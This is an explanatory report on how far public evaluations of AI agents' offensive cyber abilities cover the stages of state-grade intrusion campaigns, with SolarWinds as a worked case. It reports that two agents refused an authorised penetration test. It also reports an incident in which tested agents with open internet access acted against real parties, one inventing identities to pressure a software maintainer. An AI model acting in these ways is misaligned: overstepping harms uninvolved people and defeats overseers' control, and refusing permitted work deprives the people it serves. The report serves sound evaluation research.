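# What public AI results can and cannot show about state-grade cyber intrusion campaigns

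## What does a state-grade intrusion campaign involve?

An intrusion campaign is a sustained, planned effort to break into an organisation and reach a goal there, such as stealing data. Intelligence services and military units run many of the most serious ones. Governments were publicly warning about such campaigns by 2005, when British and American alerts described emails that planted data-stealing software on chosen recipients' machines (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*). Security specialists call the groups behind these campaigns advanced persistent threats, or APTs. These groups have money and training, choose their victims, and try again after a failure.

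AI developers, government institutes and academics publish results from testing how well AI systems do parts of an intrusion campaign, such as finding a software flaw or moving through a simulated network. How much these results show about a whole campaign depends on what else it involves.

### The seven stages

A campaign has seven parts: reconnaissance, initial access, exploitation, lateral movement, persistence, exfiltration and operational security. The first six happen in rough order, and operational security continues throughout.

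Reconnaissance means choosing a target and learning who works there, what software it runs and which suppliers it trusts. The attacker needs time, sources of information and some judgement about which target is worth the effort, and has succeeded once they know enough to pick a way in. Defenders see very little of this because an attacker can read conference programmes and mailing lists without touching the target's machines. The only detection method Hutchins and colleagues list for this stage is analysing visits to the organisation's website.

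Initial access gives the attacker a foothold, the first machine or account they control inside the target's network. Even a junior employee's laptop is enough. The attacker might get in through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a supplier with a connection to the target. The defender may see the email or a login from an unusual place, and an alert employee is often the best means of detection.

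Exploitation is the use of a flaw to gain access or control, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. The most prized exploits are for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, for which no fix exists. Exploitation succeeds when the attacker's code runs on the machine or an ordinary account gains powers it should not have. Monitoring software on the machine may raise an alert. It is less likely to recognise a zero-day, but it may recognise what the attacker does next. This stage overlaps with initial access, because attackers may exploit a flaw to get in, and it often recurs once they are inside.

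Attackers rarely find the valuable data at their initial foothold, so they move to other machines and accounts in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. This requires knowledge of the internal network and, usually, other people's passwords or access rights. It succeeds when the attacker reaches the target systems. Lateral movement shows up in logs as unusual logins, such as an account used on a machine that its owner has no reason to use, or many accounts used from one machine. These traces are useful only if somebody reads the logs.

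Persistence means keeping access through restarts, password changes and repairs. A careful attacker wants several independent ways back in, so that the loss of one does not end the campaign. Success can only be judged over time. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, kept access to some American infrastructure networks for years. Defenders can look for new accounts, altered settings and machines that regularly contact an unfamiliar address.

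Exfiltration is moving stolen data out of the organisation. The attacker has to find the data, gather it, and send it through a channel to a machine that does not lead back to the attacker. A spy usually also wants the theft to go unnoticed, because a government that learns of it can change its plans. The defender can notice the outgoing traffic if its volume or destination is unusual.

The last element is operational security, the attacker's care not to be noticed, identified or stopped. It takes discipline and knowledge of what the defender monitors. When it succeeds, nobody investigates or an investigation finds nothing, so the defender sees only the lapses. How much it matters depends on whether the network has active defenders, meaning people or automated systems that investigate alerts and act against an intruder during the attack. Without them, an attacker can set off alerts and still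 not be stopped.

### Kill chain, ATT&CK and a view from the NSA

Defenders have two standard descriptions of intrusions. The older is the "kill chain", which Hutchins and colleagues at the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed from a military term for the steps of finding and striking a target. It has seven phases. The first is reconnaissance. In the second, weaponization, the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file. The next three, delivery, exploitation and installation, put that program on the victim's machine. The sixth, command and control, sets up the channel through which the intruder directs the program, and the last, "actions on objectives", covers everything after that.

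The other is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under "tactics", which IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* describes as the attacker's goals at a given time. MITRE updates the catalogue as attackers' behaviour changes. According to its *Updates* for October 2026, the current version adds techniques that use AI, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

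Both are defenders' tools. Rob Joyce gave a rarer account from the attacking side in January 2016, at the USENIX Enigma security conference. He was then chief of Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. His talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), was about what most frustrates people who do that work. Schneier's *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* lists the six phases into which Joyce divided an intrusion. The three schemes correspond to the seven stages roughly as follows.

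| Stage | Kill chain | Joyce's phases | ATT&CK tactics (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance; resource development |
| Initial access | Weaponization; delivery | Initial exploitation | Initial access |
| Exploitation | Exploitation | Initial exploitation | Execution; privilege escalation |
| Lateral movement | Part of actions on objectives | Move laterally | Credential access; lateral movement |
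| Persistence | Installation; command and control | Establish persistence; install tools | Persistence |
| Exfiltration | Part of actions on objectives | Collect, exfiltrate and exploit | Collection; exfiltration |
| Operational security | No phase | No phase | Stealth; defense impairment |

The bottom row, operational security, has no matching phase in the kill chain or Joyce's list. ATT&CK long had a Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE's *Updates* for April 2026 split into Stealth (roughly, hiding from the defences) and Defense Impairment (roughly, damaging them). D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* quotes a MITRE presenter's explanation that attackers evade defences "throughout your entire attack life cycle", which made evasion a poor fit for a list of separate goals.

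Joyce also played down zero-days, saying that in a large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without them, by easier and less risky routes. As the head of a secret hacking unit, Joyce had reasons to understate the importance of secret tools, but the political scientist Max Smeets, who quotes the remark, agrees with it. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, points out that attackers can also use flaws that the maker knows about but has not fixed, and flaws with a fix that the victim has not yet installed. Makers of industrial control systems take 150 days on average to produce a fix, and operators may then be slow to install it.

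In real campaigns, attackers repeat these steps. They must do reconnaissance on each new machine, may need another exploit to get into a locked system, and have to start over if they lose their foothold. According to press reports that Smeets cites, the British agency GCHQ broke into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom in stages between 2010 and 2011, getting deeper each time.

Repetition matters to the kill chain's central claim, which is that an attacker must get through every phase, so a defender can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues support this claim with a case from March 2009, when an attacker sent three rounds of booby-trapped emails to Lockheed Martin staff. The first two, on 3 and 4 March, used the same flaw in Adobe's PDF software, which Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The third, on 23 March, came from a new sender, went to new recipients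 and used a zero-day, a PowerPoint flaw that Microsoft did not know about. It still failed, because the attacker had reused the same backdoor (a hidden program that lets an intruder back in) and an internet address from the second round, and the analysts recognised them.

Careless work at one stage can therefore make excellent work at another worthless. The case is favourable to the theory, though, because the defenders chose it, had seen this attacker before, and were unusually good. Breaking the chain also stops only that attempt. An attacker who can afford to replace every tool and address may try again, and Hutchins and colleagues advise defenders to make this as expensive as possible.

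### One campaign from start to finish: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor in Orion's updates and used it to spy on some of SolarWinds' customers. In April 2021 the United States and Britain attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR (*SolarWinds Compromise*, from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency). Russia denied involvement. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) lists the case among the few events that shaped the security industry's understanding of attacks through suppliers.

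The reconnaissance is the least visible part. The attackers chose Orion, a product that many worthwhile targets already ran and trusted. Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said the compromise probably took months to plan and carry out (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*).

The attackers gained initial access twice, first at the supplier, SolarWinds, and then at its customers. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity then known to September 2019. The attackers made harmless-looking changes to the October 2019 version of Orion, apparently to test whether they could insert code. They began inserting the backdoor into releases on 20 February 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded it, according to a statement by the House Oversight Committee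 Democrats.

In the exploitation stage, the attackers relied on customers' trust in SolarWinds and needed no programming flaw at the customers' end. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) explains that the backdoor arrived inside an update with SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so administrators installed it themselves. After the break-in, the backdoor reported which network it was in, and the attackers used this second round of reconnaissance to choose their targets. They pursued about 100 companies and at least nine federal agencies, fewer than one in a hundred of the organisations that had downloaded the update.

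Inside those networks the attackers moved from machine to machine mostly with legitimate credentials and left little malicious software behind. They did not depend on the original backdoor to keep their access. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study SolarWinds* (2025) judges that they probably planted further means of access in many victims' networks, and FireEye found that they removed backdoors once they could log in like ordinary users. In June 2020 they deleted their code from SolarWinds' systems. Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network were "likely to be compromised". That is an inference from the attackers' methods, and nobody gave a count of what they took.

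FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, called the attackers' operational security some of the best it had seen in an attack. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, its traffic resembled Orion's own, and in many cases the attackers set up separate servers for each victim. When the victim was American, they worked from servers inside the United States. Neuberger told reporters that US intelligence agencies missed the operation partly for that reason and partly because they can see little of what happens on private networks.

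Defenders saw traces of the SolarWinds campaign months before they understood them. In late May 2020 the Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion but did not grasp its significance, according to WIRED reporting cited in Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. SolarWinds investigated two customers' reports, one of them with help from two outside security companies, and found no backdoor. FireEye discovered the campaign after someone tried to register an unauthorised device on its network, prompting an internal investigation that led to Orion, according to GBH's *Why Russia May Have Stepped Up Its Hacking Game* (2021). SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, and FireEye published its findings the next day.

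Idaho National Laboratory later reconstructed the attack from the perspective of an American energy provider that installed the update in March 2020. It counted 19 steps and 243 observables, or traces a defender could in principle have noticed. The campaign lasted nine months.

### What makes a campaign state-grade

"State-grade" describes the resources and skill behind a campaign, not who runs it, since states also run cheap, crude operations and a few criminal groups are very skilled. The most widely used scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to prevent the theft of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts in security and AI, then sorted attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5.

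RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. Such an operation is comparable to the work of about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also draw on infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades, and on powers that only a state has, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. OC4 also includes serious state operations, while OC3 includes a mix of hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees.

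RAND lists 38 methods of attack, including some that aren't hacking, such as bribing or blackmailing staff, having an agent apply for a job and breaking into the building. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for anyone below OC4. States can also spread their costs over several operations. A browser exploit might cost $500,000, but an intelligence service that already owns one pays far less to use it again.

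These levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Many of the national security specialists among them said that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. The publicly known cases are therefore a skewed sample of operations that somebody caught. SolarWinds is one of these cases, and the accounts by FireEye and SolarWinds give no figures for the attackers' staff or budget that would settle where it falls on RAND's scale.

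More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command, and Smeets argues that most observers underestimate what an effective one requires. He sorts the requirements into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first. A force needs specialists who find flaws, write tools and operate them. It also needs linguists, analysts who know the target's country and institutions, lawyers who approve the plan, and strategists who can explain the operation's purpose. Sometimes it needs someone on site. A Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel get the Stuxnet virus into Iran's nuclear programme.

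Infrastructure includes the servers and internet addresses that an operation uses up, which can be cheap. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Preparatory infrastructure costs more. It includes databases of possible targets, such as GCHQ's database of engineers who run networks around the world, and places to test tools before using them, such as cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. Evaluators of AI systems also use cyber ranges, but a state can build one to resemble the particular network it means to enter.

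Smeets writes about military forces, which carry out sabotage as well as spying, so a campaign limited to espionage may need fewer lawyers and planners than the full list suggests. A state's resources also do not guarantee a clean operation. *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Hear This Idea's introduction to an interview with Smeets, notes that past operations often look messier and less successful than press coverage implies.

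### What "hardened" can mean

Defenders vary as much as attackers do. A hardened network is one its owners have built and maintained to resist skilled attackers, but writers have very different standards for how resistant it must be. Hutchins and colleagues use "hardening" for the routine work of patching promptly, choosing sensible settings and logging what happens across a company. They add that APTs regularly get past these measures.

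Security Level 5, at the other extreme, is the highest of the five levels of protection that RAND matched to its five levels of attacker. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says it "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. Few ordinary businesses could work under the conditions that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sketches for such a site: a purpose-built facility with strictly separated parts, fixed software, limited connections to the outside, and data diodes, which let information flow in one direction only.

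The difference between these meanings affects what a successful attack proves. RAND's estimates of which attackers can use which methods assume, for most methods, an average technology company with basic protection, so they are weak evidence about a site at Security Level 5. The victims of the SolarWinds attack fell somewhere in between. House Oversight Committee Democrats judged that they included technology companies with some of the best cybersecurity in the world. The backdoor reached SolarWinds' customers through a routine update.

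## Which stages do public AI tests cover, and why are some left out?

Public tests of AI systems cover exploitation and lateral movement much better than the other five stages. Most of these tests evaluate an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to run commands, read the results and choose its next move. Testers decide where the agent starts, what counts as success and whether anyone tries to stop it. Those choices largely determine which stages the results give evidence about.

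### Where each kind of test starts and stops

The most common test is a puzzle task called capture-the-flag. The agent is given a single program or small system with a planted weakness, and the test ends when it finds a hidden string of text, the "flag". Usually nobody defends the system. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on puzzles that range from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that typically require ten years of security experience.

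The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the limits of the 50 puzzles used to test one model. The puzzles are isolated from each other and from the internet, and they do not test persistence or attacks on hardened real targets. The report concludes that a high score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model would help real attackers. A high score may not be necessary, though, because a model that wrote convincing deceptive emails could help a campaign without solving any cryptography puzzles.

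Exploit benchmarks start from a piece of software and end with a working exploit, again with no defender. In some, the agent starts with information about the flaw, as in the ExploitBench test reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In others, it gets only a real, up-to-date product and an objective, as in the FrontierCyber tests described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers.

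Cyber ranges let the agent attack a whole simulated network. AISI's ranges begin at initial network access, while *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives the agent only the exposed entry points. The test ends when the agent controls the required machines or reaches a protected piece of data. Most ranges have no active defenders, though *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares how attackers perform in the same scenarios with and without AI defenders. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consultancy Booz Allen, ranks models on a seven-step attack that runs from reconnaissance to control of the network and stops before any data leaves.

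Two newer kinds of test each isolate a single stage. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests stealth by running agents against small simulated web applications and having AI judges review the record afterwards for careless moves. No defender reacts during the run. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests persistence by starting the agent on a machine it has already broken into. The testers then cancel its original access, restart services or the machine, and check whether it can still get back in.

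Trials on live systems with the owner's consent are rarer. AISI had several models attack its own staging environment, a test copy of its working systems with the same detection and defences. Every model found something worth fixing. Companies also run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws in their products. Dawson and Wood drew on 11 recorded runs by AI agents in such programmes. The defences are real in both cases, but the owner's rules limit what the attacker may do, and bug-bounty work normally stops once the attacker has demonstrated the flaw.

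The last kind of evidence is reports of real incidents. In these, the attacker chooses where to start, the defenders are real, and the episode ends when the attacker finishes or somebody notices. But there is no standard task, and nobody can count the attempts that left no trace.

In the table, "tested" means that at least one public test of that kind includes the stage as a more or less complete task and scores the result. "Partly" means that tests cover a fragment of the stage, use a stand-in for it, or observe it without scoring it. The marks are judgements based on the published descriptions of the tests.

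| Kind of evidence | Reconnaissance | Initial access | Exploitation | Lateral movement | Persistence | Exfiltration | Operational security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle tasks | Partly | Partly | Tested | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Exploit benchmarks | Untested | Partly | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Cyber ranges | Partly | Partly | Tested | Tested | Partly | Partly | Partly |
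| Stealth tests | Untested | Untested | Partly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| Persistence tests | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested |
| Live trials with consent | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| Incident reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Reconnaissance is rated only "partly" covered because the tests usually involve scanning a target that someone else has chosen. They usually leave out deciding which organisation is worth spying on, as the SolarWinds attackers did when they settled on Orion. Persistence is rated no more than "partly" covered, even in the tests devoted to it, because they check whether access survives a quick series of disruptions, not whether it lasts for months.

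The rows, taken together, are also not a test of a single campaign. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that the benchmarks use different tasks, software around the model and criteria for success, so their scores are not directly comparable and do not estimate real-world risk.

NIST and AISI use the label "end-to-end" for tests that cover different stages. NIST uses it for building an exploit for a known flaw, and AISI uses it for an attack that begins with access to the network. Neither test includes choosing a target or getting in from outside.

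### What researchers have studied

Academic research is skewed in a similar way. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) surveys 100 peer-reviewed papers, published between January 2023 and March 2026, on AI agents doing security work of any kind, including defence. Of these, 34 fall under penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) and related exercises. The survey's table gives percentages, which are also paper counts because the sample is exactly 100, and they match the papers listed in the text.

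Reconnaissance appears in 17 papers and initial access in 14. Privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions on a machine already entered, appears in three. Lateral movement and exfiltration appear in two each, and no paper covers persistence. Twenty-five papers automate attack exercises in a broad sense, and seven use puzzle tasks. A paper can count under several headings.

The survey also lists 14 papers with a "full end-to-end" penetration test, but most of these tests end soon after the break-in. They are the same 14 papers that the survey lists under initial access. Only two of them also appear under lateral movement, and only one, a study of attack agents running on locally hosted models, appears under exfiltration. The other exfiltration paper is AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can trick AI assistants and has little to do with breaking into networks.

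Nie and colleagues left out work available only as a preprint, and their search closed in March 2026. These limits exclude many of the tests in the table above, including those from AI companies and governments. They also counted a paper under an activity only if it explicitly described that activity. Their counts are therefore good evidence of what academics have focused on, but weaker evidence of what anyone has tested. For instance, they counted no papers under persistence, but Chen and colleagues published a benchmark for it within six months of the search closing.

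### Google DeepMind's search for the costly steps

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, an earlier attempt to decide what ought to be tested, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) started with the company's records of misuse. They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, including the use of Google's Gemini models by known APT groups. Attackers had asked for help with tasks such as researching published flaws, making scam emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents in large collections.

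The team combined these records with databases of past attacks and chose types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI. This gave seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working), interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks with zero-days.

The researchers next looked for each chain's bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or expertise. Speeding up a step that was already easy changes little, but if AI replaces months of expert work, many more people can carry out the attack. To find the bottlenecks, the researchers used detailed timelines of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, and asked experts to estimate the relative costs of the phases in historical cases. They compare the method to measuring inflation, with a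 "basket" of typical attacks that they update as attackers' methods change and use to work out how much cheaper AI makes those attacks.

They then picked 50 unpublished puzzles that matched the bottlenecks, from Pattern Labs, a company now called Irregular. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11 of them. It succeeded in 40% of attempts on operational security, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and about 6% on exploiting flaws. Those figures are far out of date. On Irregular's newer set of puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 52% on evasion, which reverses the earlier order, although the tasks differ.

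Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that earlier evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and persistence, where they thought AI had significant potential. Their own tests only partly fill this gap. The model had 30 commands per puzzle, far too few to show whether an attacker could stay in a network for months. The framework is meant to score how much cheaper AI makes an attack, but the main results are solve rates. The misuse records show what attackers asked an AI model for, which may differ from what worked. Some of the seven chains, such as denial of service, have little to do with a long spying operation.

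Several of the missing tests have since appeared. Chen and colleagues gave five AI agents 203 persistence tasks, with three tries at each. Success rates ranged from 28% to 45%, and fell to between 6% and 13% on tasks where the testers had switched on the systems' built-in security controls. These controls only block certain actions and do not investigate alerts or hunt for intruders, so although Chen and colleagues call this extension "active defense", it does not include active defenders in the sense used here. StealthBench and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* cover parts of evasion.

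Ranges have also become harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted way in.

None of these newer tests requires an agent to choose its own target. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) also found that the benchmarks it reviewed did not cover command and control, the sixth phase of the kill chain.

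### Gaps that money could close

Long tests are expensive, but the AI itself is probably not the main expense. AISI paid roughly $85 for a full-length run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on a range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The SolarWinds campaign lasted nine months. If an agent worked around the clock for that long and the cost rose in proportion, a run would cost about $28,000. Ten runs, the number AISI averaged on that range, would cost about $280,000. This estimate is crude, and a state campaign involves many people working at once, but an AI company or a government could afford that amount.

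The network would probably cost more. Somebody has to build it, then spend months simulating believable staff and traffic, installing updates and repairing what breaks. Without that activity, the intruder would only have to keep its access to a network where nothing happens.

More money would not make a long test finish sooner, however. AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had for the first time completed its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December, two newer models had solved its hardest range. A nine-month test begun in April would still have been running then, on a model that others had already overtaken. Testers can shorten a test by forcing restarts one after another, as Chen and colleagues do, but this leaves out slow developments, such as an analyst becoming suspicious in the fifth month.

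The lack of active defenders is another gap that a larger budget could narrow. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An institute could hire a security team to defend a range, but fair comparisons would be difficult because people learn from the first attack and are better prepared for the second, and one team may be much more skilled than another. AI defenders can start afresh each time, but they may not make the mistakes that real defenders do. A realistic test would need defenders who sometimes miss things, as the Justice Department did with the odd traffic from its copy of Orion.

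### Gaps that law and secrecy keep open

Breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in many countries, under laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An owner can consent to an attack on its own systems, but not on anyone else's. This rules out a faithful test of a campaign like SolarWinds, because thousands of the supplier's customers would each have to agree, and an organisation that has agreed to an attack is already expecting it. Employers send their own staff fake scam emails as a drill, but an agent that researches strangers online and approaches them under a false name affects people who never agreed to take part.

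In July 2026, AISI learned by accident that agents being tested can take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber-range exercise in which the agents had open internet access, mainly so that they could download tools. Agents took such action in ten of the runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

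AISI now requires its testers to justify any internet access, and is building finer controls and live monitoring into its ranges. These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder to test reconnaissance and initial access, which in real campaigns depend on the open internet and the people who use it. Testers could use simulated employees and suppliers instead, and more funding could produce better ones. But only tests on real people can show whether an agent that fools a simulated employee would also fool a real one.

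Some details are withheld only temporarily. Irregular has not published the technical details of the zero-days that GPT-6 Astra found, because the flaws may still be present in systems in use. It is reporting them to the parties concerned, and the details could be published once fixes are in place. Testers also keep puzzles private so that the answers do not end up in a model's training data, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with their 50 puzzles. Outsiders then have to rely on the testers' account of how hard and realistic the tasks are.

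Governments keep their secrets longer, and do not publish what their networks can detect, which exploits their intelligence services hold or which of their operations went unnoticed. According to RAND's interviewees, many top-level attacks never became public. Without details of those attacks, testers cannot check whether their tasks resemble what the best attackers do. Some of this knowledge may reach testers indirectly. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when building its harder ranges, and the Centre is part of GCHQ, which both defends British networks and breaks into foreign ones.

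## What do public results show about choosing targets and getting in from outside?

AI agents can map an organisation's exposed machines and find ways into some of them, and AI-written emails get people to click about as often as emails by human experts. There is much less public evidence on whether an AI system could pick a worthwhile target, obtain a stolen password or win over an insider.

### Mapping machines and researching people

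Reconnaissance involves two different jobs. The technical one is to find out which of the target's machines are reachable from the internet, what software they run and where they look weak. The other is to research the target's people, suppliers and routines, such as who looks after the payroll system, which contractor services it and when staff expect an invoice.

Public tests cover the technical work fairly well once someone else has chosen the target. Attackers have long had free network scanners, so agents differ mainly in what they do with the results. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents and human professionals on a university's network. One agent, Incalmo, stalled in early reconnaissance and found nothing, while others mostly reported weaknesses that a scanner alone would flag.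 The professional who placed first had studied the university's outward-facing systems at length beforehand, which Lin and colleagues think sped up the work.

When tests have AI research people, the purpose is mostly to write a convincing email to someone already on a list. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes an AI tool that searched online for information about recruited participants, built profiles of them and used the profiles to write tailored emails. The information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the tool produced inaccurate profiles for 4% of participants. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced messages for 600 members of the British Parliament. Politicians are easy to research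 because so much about their work is public.

A spy has the harder problem of finding, among several thousand employees, the few who can open the right files, and then working out whose emails they trust. No public test appears to score an AI system on these tasks, or on identifying the suppliers an organisation depends on. Such a test looks feasible, since a company could volunteer, let an agent research it from public sources, and compare the agent's conclusions with its own staff list and contracts.

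### The main ways in

An attacker who has chosen a target has five main ways in: exploiting an exposed system such as a website, logging in with a stolen password, deceiving a member of staff, coming through a supplier, or using an insider or somebody who can enter the building. Lin and colleagues, drawing on industry reports, write that most real breaches involve stolen passwords, combinations of bad settings, phishing (deceptive messages) and unpatched flaws. Only one route has to work, so an AI system that is good at one and useless at the rest could still get in if the target is weak there.

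Passwords matter a great deal in real breaches but play little part in public tests. Logging in with a password takes no skill, but it is hard to get one that still works, perhaps from a criminal seller or an earlier breach, and to pass any second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. In the university trial, contestants tried default and weak passwords, but nobody had to steal an account because the organisers gave each of them an ordinary one.

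### ARTEMIS on a live university network

That trial is the most realistic public test of the first route, exposed systems. The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Seven sections were open to the internet, and the other five could be reached only through the university's private connection. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also entered six existing AI agents and one of their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising AI model assigns jobs to other agents, and a separate component checks findings before they are submitted.

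ARTEMIS competed in two versions. One used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for everything else. Each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The table shows the winner and every AI agent that found anything.

| Contestant | Place (of 15) | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
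| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depends partly on the scoring. By number of valid findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each. Lin and colleagues instead awarded points for how hard a flaw was to find and exploit, plus one to eight points for its severity. But an easy flaw would be just as useful to an intruder who only wants to get in.

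Of the three agents missing from the table, Incalmo got stuck, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS ran on the same models as those two and never refused, so their zeros don't measure how well the models could have done.

ARTEMIS made more false reports than the professionals, eight of whom submitted nothing invalid. In one case it reported a successful login when the site had sent it back to the login page. It worked through text commands and struggled with graphical interfaces, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. Working through text commands helped in another case, where modern browsers would not open an old server's page. The professionals gave up on that server, but ARTEMIS got in.

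Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed. With enough help it found each one at least once, which suggests that its main weakness was in choosing where to look. The researchers also emphasise that ARTEMIS costs $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. However, the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The biggest limitation is that the university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS found weaknesses, but the trial did not test whether it could have used them before an unwarned defender stopped it. The contestants had four days of access, whereas a commercial test usually takes one to two weeks, and the rules barred phishing.

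The trial is also an imperfect test of getting in from outside. Its accounts had the permissions of an ordinary student, roughly what a thief with a student's password would have, and its ranking combines findings from the public and private sections of the network. However, the AI models date from 2025, and current ones would probably find more.

### AI-written phishing

The 2024 study with the profiling tool is the most useful one on deceiving staff because it measured whether people clicked. It compared four kinds of email across 101 participants. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a person had checked and adjusted got 56%.

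With about 25 people per group, each of the higher rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The study is good evidence that tailored emails beat generic ones, but weaker evidence that AI and human experts are equally good. Unlike ministry staff, its participants had signed up for a study, and the AI models it used are now two years old.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) has a far larger sample, about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation. AI-written emails worked at least as well as human-written ones. However, "lateral" phishing comes from inside the organisation, for instance from a colleague's account, so the result is more relevant to an intruder who already controls an account than to one who is still outside.

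Two studies from 2026 help to explain why tailoring works, though neither result is a click rate. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 American workers gave 1,436 ratings of emails, and the odds that they said they would click rose 28% with each additional level of personalisation. If 20% of people would click on an email, a 28% rise in the odds brings that to only about 24%. People may also misjudge what they would do when busy.

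*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that an AI model had written from people's public social media posts. Participants rated these emails 4.17 for realism and a comparison set 3.77. The more personal an email seemed to participants, the less suspicious they found it. This is a correlation between opinions about the same emails, so it does not prove that the personal details made people less suspicious.

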